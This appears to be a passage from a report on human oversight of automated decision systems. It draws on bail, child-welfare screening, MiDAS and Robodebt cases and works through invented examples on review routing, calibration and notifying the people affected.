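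Later work on hiring supports this finding. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and simulated AI advice favoured some of them by race to varying degrees. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in the advice.

### Screeners who had the call and the records

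In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the children are to be harmed or return to the county's attention. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

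For some time after the launch, a fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. Researchers could not ethically have caused these errors on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the accident to compare the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, across 11,802 reports up to December 2017.

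The tool changed which reports screeners sent for investigation. They investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall share stayed at about 45%. They also overrode the tool more often when it was wrong, investigating 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault.

In the terms of the benefits office, the screeners overrode 43% of the wrong labels. They overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, so their rate for the correct ones must have been lower. The 43% is only a rough catch rate, because the caller may have said something that justified an investigation even when the label was wrong.

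The screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and for 15% of the rest. This suggests that the screeners had identified children who needed help, and had not merely worked out the score the tool should have shown.

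De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear correction when scores were too high, except in the highest band. This matters to the benefits office, where every wrong flag is a false accusation. Its reviewers have to reject mistaken suspicions, which the screeners did less reliably than noticing danger behind a low score. Reviewing unflagged claims would be closer to the task the screeners did better.

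De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the success largely to what the screeners could see. Screeners had the content of the call, which the tool never used, and they could open the county's records directly, where a family's history was still correct while the tool was receiving zeros. They had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. The researchers can't say how much each factor contributed, because they were analysing past decisions and couldn't vary the conditions. They also couldn't test whether screeners hired after the launch would have done as well.

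The screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. Among the cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low, as one would expect if they had formed their own view from the call and the file. The outcome for a child in danger is the same whether the screener recognized that the score was wrong or hardly looked at it.

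The screeners had little effect on fairness. After the launch, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. The screeners' adherence to the mandatory label didn't appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty.

### Judges who used extra information badly

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges see an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. They also see details the algorithm doesn't use, such as a full description of the charges and any concerns that a pretrial officer has noted. The law tells them to consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime.

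Judges differ in how many people they release, so comparing their misconduct rates directly would confuse leniency with skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores. Let *M* be the misconduct rate among the people the judge released and *A* the rate among those the algorithm would have released. If *M* − *A* is positive, the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

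*A* is hard to find because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. But cases reach the judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant a stricter judge detains. The researchers compared judges and extrapolated to estimate the misconduct rate for everyone below a given score. The estimate depends on that extrapolation, though several ways of doing it gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

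Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same shares.

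The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have told them apart by checking override rates. They also had similar years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges differed from the others in how they used information the algorithm lacked. To isolate the effect of that information, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions using only the data available to both the judges and the first algorithm. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so the extra information was helping them. The other judges' decisions were worse than predicted, so they would have done better by consistently applying their own habits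 to the shared data and ignoring everything else.

The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the pretrial officer's warnings. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases, with no detectable gain in safety. In a survey, they attached more importance to race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay.

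The judges may have been pursuing something other than low misconduct, in which case they were not failing at their own task. Angelova and colleagues found the same pattern across several definitions of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Comparing reviewers on a single outcome would be much less fair in an office where they may legitimately weigh hardship or the cost of an investigation.

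Research on other professions is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode a job test made worse hires. But they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

Following the algorithm more closely also doesn't necessarily mean using it better. In a follow-up study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants as the algorithm advised. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and misconduct rates had barely changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied Kentucky, where judges received recommendations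 in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who can point to the recommendation presumably has less to fear if a release goes wrong.

### What makes an error catchable

The screeners and the judges both had information that the software lacked, but only the screeners clearly benefited from it as a group. Extra information therefore seems nearly necessary for catching errors, but not sufficient. The catch rate is *c* = *vd*, where *v* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer's information could expose and *d* is the share of those that the reviewer recognises and corrects.

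Suppose the benefits office's 1,000 wrong flags fall into three groups. One reviewer reads the file. Another reads the file and also rings the employer. The numbers are invented:

| Cause of the wrong flag | Wrong flags | Caught from the file | Caught from the file and a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer filed the same wages twice | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| The income was compensation, which the rules disregard | 500 | 0 | 350 |
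| Nobody can establish the facts in time | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 590 |

The catch rate rises from 24% to 59%, although both reviewers are equally good at reading files. No amount of training will enable the reviewer who only reads to catch more than 30%. If the office pushed for more corrections, that reviewer would have to guess. Cancelling a random fifth of the remaining flags would correct another 152 wrong ones but also cancel up to 1,800 right ones.

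A study of radiologists offers some support for this. As Angelova and colleagues report, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

Whether a reviewer can find an error from the case file depends partly on the kind of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where somebody could in principle establish the right answer now, from predictions about what people will do. A caseworker can use last month's wages to prove that an overpayment flag is wrong, but nobody can prove that a defendant would have come to court. A reviewer can still correct a wrong input to a forecast, such as someone else's criminal record, but has no comparable way to recognise a forecast that will turn out to be wrong.

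This distinction makes review look more promising in the benefits office than in the bail court, provided the office's system flags overpayments that have already happened. If it predicts which claimants are likely to commit fraud, reviewers have the same problem as the judges. They may see that a claimant has moved house three times but not know whether that makes fraud more likely. Some judges handled such details well, but a manager would have had no obvious way to select them.

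Reviewers also need access to the original records. A summary that gives only total wages would hide the double filing. If a caseworker can see only the system's own inputs, an error in those inputs affects the check as well as the output. The Allegheny screeners could catch the false zeros partly because the county still gave them access to the older data system.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

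Experimenters who want a fair comparison usually give the person and the machine the same information. Gaudeul and colleagues restricted their models to the applicant details that the professionals would see. This removes a professional's main advantage, which is access to information the machine lacks. The resulting catch rates are a reasonable guide only for an office whose reviewers have just the information given to the system and may not contact anyone.

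The participants also differ from professionals. In the 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. But experts don't always make better supervisors. Sele and Chugunova note that earlier research suggests experts might have relied on the model less than the students in their study did, and so done worse. The hiring and lending professionals gained nothing from good advice, and the bail judges were experts working on real cases.

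Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful or less. A student in Zurich could earn at most 15 Swiss francs for an accurate guess, while a screener who dismisses a call may leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that screeners would treat hypothetical calls in a laboratory as they treat real ones. Fear of blame can make reviewers more thorough, or, as the Kentucky results suggest, it can lead them to use the recommendation as an excuse.

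A single session also can't reproduce years of the same work, with its month-end backlogs and the slow loss of practice that worried Bainbridge. Errors are often far more common in experiments than on the job. The AI in the bird and hotel tasks was wrong 27% of the time, so participants met a mistake every few minutes. A caseworker checking a system that is wrong 2% of the time might go through 50 files to find one, and a catch rate from the bird task is weak evidence of how alert that person will be by the fortieth file.

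Laboratory experimenters have the advantage of knowing the right answers, which people in offices rarely do. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, planted incorrect advice in simulated court cases and so could show that it altered people's verdicts. In the field, a wrongly stopped payment looks like any other stopped payment until someone investigates it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the screeners only because Allegheny County found a fault in its own tool and disclosed it. They remark that such faults are common but that organisations rarely disclose them. The published field evidence may therefore come disproportionately from organisations that supervise their systems well.

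## Signalling an output to the person it concerns

A reviewer who lacks the facts can sometimes get them from the person the output concerns. A benefits claimant whose employer filed her wages twice knows what she earned that month, while a caseworker has to find out. The benefits office can therefore send her the output before or instead of acting on it. The office can also combine signalling with other arrangements. For example, after writing to her and waiting two weeks, it might pass the case to a caseworker for approval or let the payment stop.

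### Three uses of a signal

Suppose the letter lists two reports of €1,400 from her employer, one on March 3 and one on March 4, with a request to confirm that both are right. She can then correct any error, but this works only if somebody reads her reply and can cancel the flag.

A signal can also let its recipient act differently. If a benefits office tells a claimant before the payment run that her hours will take her over the earnings limit, she can report them in time to avoid a debt. Staff don't have to judge a reply, because the result depends on what she does next.

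The last use is to let people protect themselves. A warning that Friday's payment will stop gives the claimant time to talk to her landlord or find an adviser, even though it doesn't correct the wrong flag. A bank's warning about a suspicious payment gives a customer the chance to keep their money.

A single message may serve all of these purposes poorly. To correct a wage record, the claimant needs dates, amounts and a way to reply, but a customer about to press "send" will probably read one or two lines.

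### What Twitter's prompt changed

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes an experiment that Twitter ran from February 26 to April 8, 2021. When users tried to post a reply that Twitter's software flagged as offensive, a prompt showed them their text and let them edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. Nobody else could see the reply while the prompt was open.

The researchers randomly assigned 219,052 users to receive the prompts or not. Only English replies to another person qualified for a prompt, and no user saw more than two prompts a day. Before the experiment, human raters had judged 95% of a sample of qualifying replies toxic, which suggests that few prompts were false alarms.

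Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the other group's 6.20. Their total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have made them withdraw from conversations.

After a prompt, users posted 69% of the replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. When the researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals, only 37 had become less offensive, while 23 had no substantive change, 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and three were worse. In a separate check, raters judged 34% of the revised replies inoffensive. Together with the cancellations, this means about 16% of prompts kept an offensive reply off the site.

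The overall fall was smaller than 16% because only about a third of offensive replies met the conditions for a prompt. Part of the fall came from users showing more restraint later. Users in the prompted group were 4.3% less likely to write a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer of them wrote a fifth. The answers other people gave to their qualifying replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% compared with 3.1%).

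Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. People who rarely wrote offensive replies and people who often did responded to the first prompt in the same way. The study lasted only six weeks, and all three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, but random assignment makes it good evidence that the prompt caused the fall.

A user who ignored Twitter's prompt or thought it mistaken could still post without having to prove anything to the company, so a false alarm delayed the post by a few seconds.

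### Before a tax return or a bank payment

Tax offices can also use the online form to prompt taxpayers to check a deduction before filing if it looks unusually high for their occupation. A taxpayer who typed an extra zero can fix it, and one who was exaggerating may reconsider. But an honest taxpayer with unusual expenses may give up a deduction the law allows.

To find out whether a tax prompt makes returns more accurate, the tax office would have to show it to a random half of the taxpayers it flags, then audit a sample from both halves. A fall in claimed deductions isn't enough evidence, because taxpayers may also drop valid deductions. Comparing revenue alone would count those as successes too.

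A bank's warning about a payment protects the customer from a third party. The bank may have noticed that the name on the receiving account doesn't match the name the customer typed, or that the payment is far larger than usual. The customer may be the only person who knows why they are sending the money, but a fraudster may have given them a false reason. A fraudster on the phone can also tell the customer to expect the warning and ignore it. A specific warning, for example that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account", gives the customer something to check against the caller's story.

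Counting cancelled payments would overstate the benefit, because some customers will cancel genuine payments and others will send the money through another bank. A fair test would randomly assign customers to receive the warning or not, then compare the two groups' total fraud losses and the number of genuine payments delayed. The Twitter result also gives banks a reason to keep warnings rare. A customer who has dismissed ten needless warnings may dismiss the eleventh without reading it. If a loss would be large and hard to recover, a bank can hold the payment until an employee has spoken to the customer.

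### Michigan's questionnaires

When an agency asks someone to correct a record, it also has to decide what to conclude if the person doesn't reply. Michigan's MiDAS software treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud.

According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants had 10 days to answer the MiDAS questionnaire online or 14 days to answer by post. If they missed the deadline, the agency's rules required a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally broken the law. The agency demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If they neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

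Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She said she hadn't known about the questionnaire, and she admitted deleting messages from the agency because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

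Another plaintiff had moved before the agency mailed her questionnaire. The agency collected $5,983.71 from her refunds and wages, and when it later reconsidered her case, its letter notifying her was returned undelivered. She agreed that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake, although she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. The agency could not tell from her silence whether she had made a mistake or committed fraud.

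Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a 93% error rate for MiDAS, but only among the cases the state had reviewed by then. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count, which covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone, still about twice the rate for the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

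In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The software had therefore often detected a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud, since it had no way to determine intent. Having staff decide cases by hand didn't necessarily help, because they could use the same rules, which treated a missing reply as fraud.

Even refunds were hard to deliver. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) asked the public to help find about 500 people who had still not claimed theirs.

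### Australia's Robodebt letters

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, made a similar choice on a larger scale. In 2016 it launched an online system, later known as Robodebt, that compared the earnings people had declared with income their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, the system sent a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct them. If the recipient didn't respond or left gaps, the system filled in the missing earnings with an average of the tax-office income.

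Averaging could create a debt for someone who had declared everything correctly. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when they claimed benefits they were entitled to. Averaging the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the calculation shows undeclared income in every fortnight the worker claimed benefits.

Glenn (2017), Australia's acting ombudsman, investigated the scheme in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. He described how the department saved work by no longer using its powers to get wage details from employers, leaving recipients to find them. The department planned about 783,000 of these checks in 2016–17, compared with roughly 20,000 a year when staff did them. People who didn't make contact could be charged an automatic 10% recovery fee, although some had never received the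 letter.

About 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate, since the rate was the same under the earlier manual process and these people had received a query rather than a debt. He judged the debts accurate given the information the department had at the time. But by that standard, a debt could count as accurate because the person who could have disproved it had not replied.

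Failing to respond had serious consequences. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission that later examined the scheme described deductions from current recipients' benefits. Former recipients had to arrange repayment, and if they didn't respond, the agency could send debt collectors and take their tax refunds.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for that commission, put the illegitimate debts at a total of A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people. The agency pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) reports that external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the debts and that it took court cases to stop the unlawful calculations.

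### What the notice says and who reads the reply

The notice has to tell the target what the office believes, where the information came from and what will happen next. Michigan's earlier questionnaire gave facts about the allegation, but its replacement left them out. A consulting firm had advised the agency to say that the inquiry concerned fraud and to state the possible penalty. The new form did neither, and it didn't warn people that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding. Centrelink's first letters omitted the telephone number of the team handling the cases, and many people didn't realise that the system would average their income if they left a fortnight blank.

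The benefits office should disclose the two wage entries, the sum it proposes to recover and the date the payment would stop. It doesn't have to disclose its system's score of 0.83 for the case, because the score wouldn't help the claimant find the mistake.

An official inbox is a poor way to reach people who have no reason to open it. An earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes questionnaires sent to dormant online accounts with no other notice. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* identifies the same problem among people who had moved or no longer received benefits. Others got their letters but couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. A second letter to the same address would not help them. The office could instead telephone, or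 contact an adviser who already works with the claimant.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency let people deal with it online, by telephone or in person. It also recommended that the agency record anything likely to affect a person's capacity to respond, so that staff know before they start a check.

A reasonable deadline depends on what the person has to find. The benefits office is asking about last month's wages, so two weeks may be enough to find a payslip. Michigan gave people 10 days to answer questions about claims up to six years old, and Robodebt covered periods as far back as 2010–11. If the office needs old records, it can ask the employer itself, as Centrelink used to do. It can also pause the deadline when a letter comes back undelivered.

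The reply then has to reach someone who can act on it. Michigan's software found intentional fraud if people chose certain answers on its form, even when they also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information. People who called Centrelink often reached general staff who didn't know how the system worked. Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrast this with Sweden's student welfare programme, where case officers explained the figures and people could correct wrong information immediately. This let the officers use what people knew about their own cases in the decision, which a form with fixed answers may not allow.

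### How many errors replies can correct

In the benefits office, 1,000 of the month's 10,000 flags are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly flagged people read the notice and half of those reply, the office receives 300 replies from them. It can correct at most 300 errors this way, and fewer if staff misread a reply or reject good evidence. Of the other 700 people, 400 never read the notice and 300 read it but didn't reply.

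Suppose a system wrongly flags 1,000 people, and the 300 who reply to the letter have the error corrected. The other 700 will not be a random selection. If 200 of the 1,000 have moved, are ill or can't understand the letter, and only 10 of them manage to reply, then the other 290 replies come from the remaining 800 people. The error remains for 95% of the first group and 64% of the second. An office that reported only its 300 corrections would miss this difference.

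Silence is also weak evidence that a flag is right, even when wrongly flagged people are three times as likely to reply. Suppose 10% of the 9,000 people who really were overpaid reply, and 30% of the 1,000 who were wrongly flagged. That leaves 8,100 correct flags and 700 wrong ones without a reply, so the share of wrong flags falls only from 10% of all flags to about 8% of the unanswered ones.

The next table assumes that the office resolves every reply correctly. Where a caseworker reviews the cases that get no reply, the table uses the earlier catch rate of 50% and false override rate of 5%. A wrongly stopped payment again counts as five or twenty times as harmful as an overpayment that continues.

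| If nobody replies | Payments wrongly stopped | Overpayments that continue | Harm at 5 to 1 | Harm at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment stops | 700 | 0 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| A caseworker reviews the file first | 350 | 405 | 2,155 | 7,405 |
| The payment continues | 0 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 |

Having a caseworker review the cases with no reply does the least harm at both weights, but staff would have to read 8,800 files as well as 1,200 replies, and the office could manage only 6,000 files before the payment run. Letting every payment continue would avoid that work, but anyone who had been overpaid could then keep the money by ignoring the letter.

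### Whether a signal helps fraudsters

Dishonest people can learn from notices what an office detects, especially when they can try again and see the result at once. A taxpayer could lower a false deduction until the prompt disappeared, then file the largest amount that did not trigger it. Some Twitter users adjusted in a similar way, keeping the insult but replacing letters with asterisks.

A letter about one person's wages reveals much less. Claimants generally know that employers report wages, and someone who hid a job already knows about it. The letter doesn't reveal the threshold or which other claims the system missed. The objection is stronger for a system that predicts fraud from behaviour people can easily change, such as the time of day they submit a form. With such a system, the office can ask about the facts it needs without naming the pattern that prompted the question.

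If the office would otherwise stop every flagged payment, correcting 300 wrong flags prevents as much harm, at a ratio of 5 to 1, as catching 1,500 overpayments. The letters would do more harm than good only if they helped more than 1,500 overpaid people a month escape detection, which is a sixth of those the system correctly flags. The office could watch for this by checking a random sample of claims, including some that raised no flag and some that people changed after a prompt.

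Advance warning would defeat the purpose of some investigations, for example by giving a suspect time to destroy records or move money. Anti-money-laundering laws commonly forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them. Such cases justify withholding a particular notice, but not treating a person who never received one as if they had confessed.

### Legal duties to notify

American constitutional law requires notice and a hearing before a state ends certain benefits. The Supreme Court established this for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that the same constitutional test applies when a state uses a computer system such as MiDAS.

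The protection is less clear when an agency recovers money it has already paid. By 2023 the MiDAS lawsuit had narrowed to four people who had lost no ongoing benefits. Sutton (2023) wrote for the appeals court in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that they had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took anything. The court gave two agency supervisors immunity because no clearly established law prohibited those procedures. It didn't decide whether the questionnaires were constitutional. The district court noted in 2020 that Michigan had already banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

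Australia's Royal Commission recommended that people get ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency refers it for recovery. It also wanted departments to explain on their websites, in plain language, when and how they automate decisions.

A duty to tell people that automation is used does not necessarily require showing them the output in their own case. European data-protection law requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and to give meaningful information about the logic involved, usually when they collect the data, before any output exists. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, organisations that use listed systems to make or support decisions about people will have to tell them so. The listed systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Neither duty by itself guarantees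 the claimant a letter showing the double filing before her payment stops.

California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses already using such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. Before using it on someone, a business must explain its purpose and how it works, and tell the person about their rights to opt out and to obtain information about its use. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out in some cases, including when it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules don't apply to government agencies, such as public benefits offices.

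An older federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, comes closer to what the wrongly flagged claimant needs. It generally requires an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a background report to give the applicant a copy first, so the applicant has a chance to point out errors, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else.

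## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Even after it has written to claimants and read their replies, the benefits office has more flags than its staff can check carefully. It needs a routing rule for choosing which flags go to a reviewer, and the rule can't send more than reviewers have time to check.

### What five reviewers can read

Suppose the office has five reviewers, each with 130 hours a month, or 39,000 minutes in total. Reviewing all 10,000 flags would leave them 3.9 minutes for each, enough to skim a file but not to call an employer. At 15 minutes each, they could review 2,600 flags.

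The next table compares three ways of spending those hours. It assumes that reviewers catch 20% of wrong flags when they spend 3.9 minutes on each flag and 50% when they spend 15 minutes, and that they wrongly change 5% of correct flags at either speed. The last row also assumes that the office can rank flags well enough that the riskiest 2,600 include 780 of the 1,000 wrong ones.

| Flags reviewed | Wrong flags among them | Caught | Right flags wrongly changed |
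|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, for 3.9 minutes | 1,000 | 200 | 450 |
| A random 2,600, for 15 minutes | 260 | 130 | 117 |
| The riskiest 2,600, for 15 minutes | 780 | 390 | 91 |

Reviewers who carefully read a random quarter of the outputs catch fewer errors than those who skim all of them, but they also overturn fewer correct flags. Most of the gain in the last row comes from knowing which outputs to review.

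### When a review is worth its cost

To choose flags, the office can compare its expected loss with and without a review. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong flag takes effect, so the expected loss without a review is *pL*. A review costs *c* in staff time. The reviewer catches a wrong flag with probability *d*, which leaves a loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The reviewer also cancels a right flag with probability *f*, at a loss of *M*, which adds (1 − *p*)*fM*. (In this sum *d* is the whole catch rate and *c* is a cost, unlike in the earlier ones.) Review pays if it reduces the total, which simplifies to:

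*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *M*

Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does €2,000 of harm, overriding a correct stop costs €500 and a review costs €15. If reviewers catch 50% of wrong stops and override 5% of correct ones, review is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that a stop is wrong, is above about 3.9%.

If every flag had the average 10% chance of being wrong, each review would be worth €62.50 more than it cost, and the office should hire 15 more people to review everything. But if the office can rank flags as in the table, only 3% of the remaining 7,400 are wrong. Reviewing those would lose an average of €9.25 per flag, so five reviewers are about enough.

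The break-even point depends heavily on figures the office may not know well. It rises to 7.9% if the reviewer catches only 24% of wrong flags, and falls to 0.8% if a wrongly stopped payment does €10,000 of harm.

Some wrong flags also cause larger losses than others, so the riskiest flags aren't always the ones most likely to be wrong. A flag with a 3% chance of error is worth reviewing if the error could cost a family €6,000, but a flag with a 10% chance isn't if the error would cost no one more than €200.

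All this assumes that unreviewed flags take effect, as they do under a veto window. Under an approval gate, a flag stops no payment until someone reviews it, and reviewers are there to release the correct flags. If holding back a correct flag costs the same €500 as cancelling it, review is worth its cost only when *p* is below about 31%, and the office should begin with the flags *least* likely to be wrong. Copying a routing rule from one arrangement to the other could therefore reverse the order in which flags should be reviewed.

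### Confidence thresholds, rejection and deferral

The simplest way to estimate *p* is from the system's own score. If 83% of flags with a score of 0.83 are right, then *p* is 17% for those flags, which is above the break-even point of 3.9%, so they should go to a reviewer. That break-even point corresponds to a score of about 0.96, above which flags take effect without review.

C. K. Chow set out the classic version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine could reject a character, leaving it to a person, instead of guessing. The best policy is to reject whenever the chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For the benefits office, that threshold would be €15 divided by €2,000, or 0.75%. This is lower than 3.9% because it leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes, which the office could include by adding their cost to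 the cost of a rejection.

Using a threshold also leaves out whether the system or the caseworker is more accurate on a particular kind of case. Suppose the system is right in 70% of cases involving self-employed claimants and caseworkers are right in 65%, while for people with compensation payments the system is right in 85% of cases and caseworkers in 97%. With a threshold, reviewers get the self-employed cases first because the system is least certain about them, and accuracy on those cases falls by five points. If reviewers got the compensation cases instead, accuracy on those would rise by 12 points.

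*Learning to defer* is meant to find such differences automatically. In a version that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, the system can answer "defer" as well as giving one of the usual answers. Training penalises it for each wrong answer. When it defers, the penalty depends on whether the human expert got that case wrong, and may include an added amount for the expert's time. The system therefore learns to keep a difficult case if the expert would do no better, and to defer a fairly easy one if the expert hardly ever gets such cases wrong.

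Fitting the selection rule to reviewers' strengths requires records of what they decided on many cases, along with the right answers. The office has to keep collecting these records because experienced staff leave, and a rule fitted to their strengths may not suit their replacements.

Reviewers can also change their behaviour in response to the system. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that earlier work on such triage treats people's effort and beliefs as fixed. In their experiment, people checking factual statements spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. A catch rate measured before the office introduces routing may no longer hold afterwards.

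### Where confidence misleads

All these methods need *calibrated* scores, which match how often the system is right. For example, 98% of the flags scored 0.98 should be right. Suppose the system scores 4,000 flags at 0.98 but only 90% of them are right. The office expects 80 errors and lets the flags through, but there are 400. With enough staff, reviewing the flags would have been worth €250,000 a month.

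An office can recalibrate scores if it knows how past cases turned out. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky took the raw scores that GPT-4o gave to statements from a database, sorted them into 200 bins, and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were actually true. This corrects the scores on average, but they can still be badly wrong for one group. For example, a duplicate wage filing doubles someone's recorded wages, which can make an overpayment look more certain. A claimant with a large salary might get a score of 0.97 for that reason and never reach a reviewer. The office can catch many such cases by sending every file with two identical wage entries to a person, whatever its score.

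Recalibration helps less when cases are unlike those the system was trained on, because the system may rank them poorly and adjusting the scores doesn't fix the ranking. Suppose the government introduces a new compensation payment in April. The system has no examples of it, so it treats the payment as wages and gives the resulting flags high scores. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an outside test of a sepsis model already in use. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would score the first higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

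Even perfect calibration isn't enough to decide between a person and a system. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions can sometimes do worse than even the weakest predictor, unless it essentially always follows the same one. An invented set of 200 flags shows how. Both the system and the reviewer estimate the chance that each flag is wrong:

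| System's estimate | Reviewer's estimate | Flags | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

The system and the reviewer are both calibrated. Of the 100 flags the system gives a 90% chance of being wrong, 90 are wrong, and of the 100 it gives a 40% chance, 40 are wrong. The same is true of the reviewer. Either alone would judge 150 of the 200 flags correctly. But an office that always followed whichever was more confident would get only 140 right, because in this example the more confident one is mistaken every time they disagree. High confidence is therefore not enough reason to leave a case to one party. The office needs to know who has been right in past disagreements, or to limit one party to correcting errors that are obvious once seen, which the theorem still allows.

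### Checking the flags nobody was meant to check

The office can discover the errors its routing rule misses only if it reviews some of the flags the rule would let through. Otherwise it finds errors only where it already expected them. A rule retrained on reviewed cases can then keep missing the same errors indefinitely, because its training data never includes them. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

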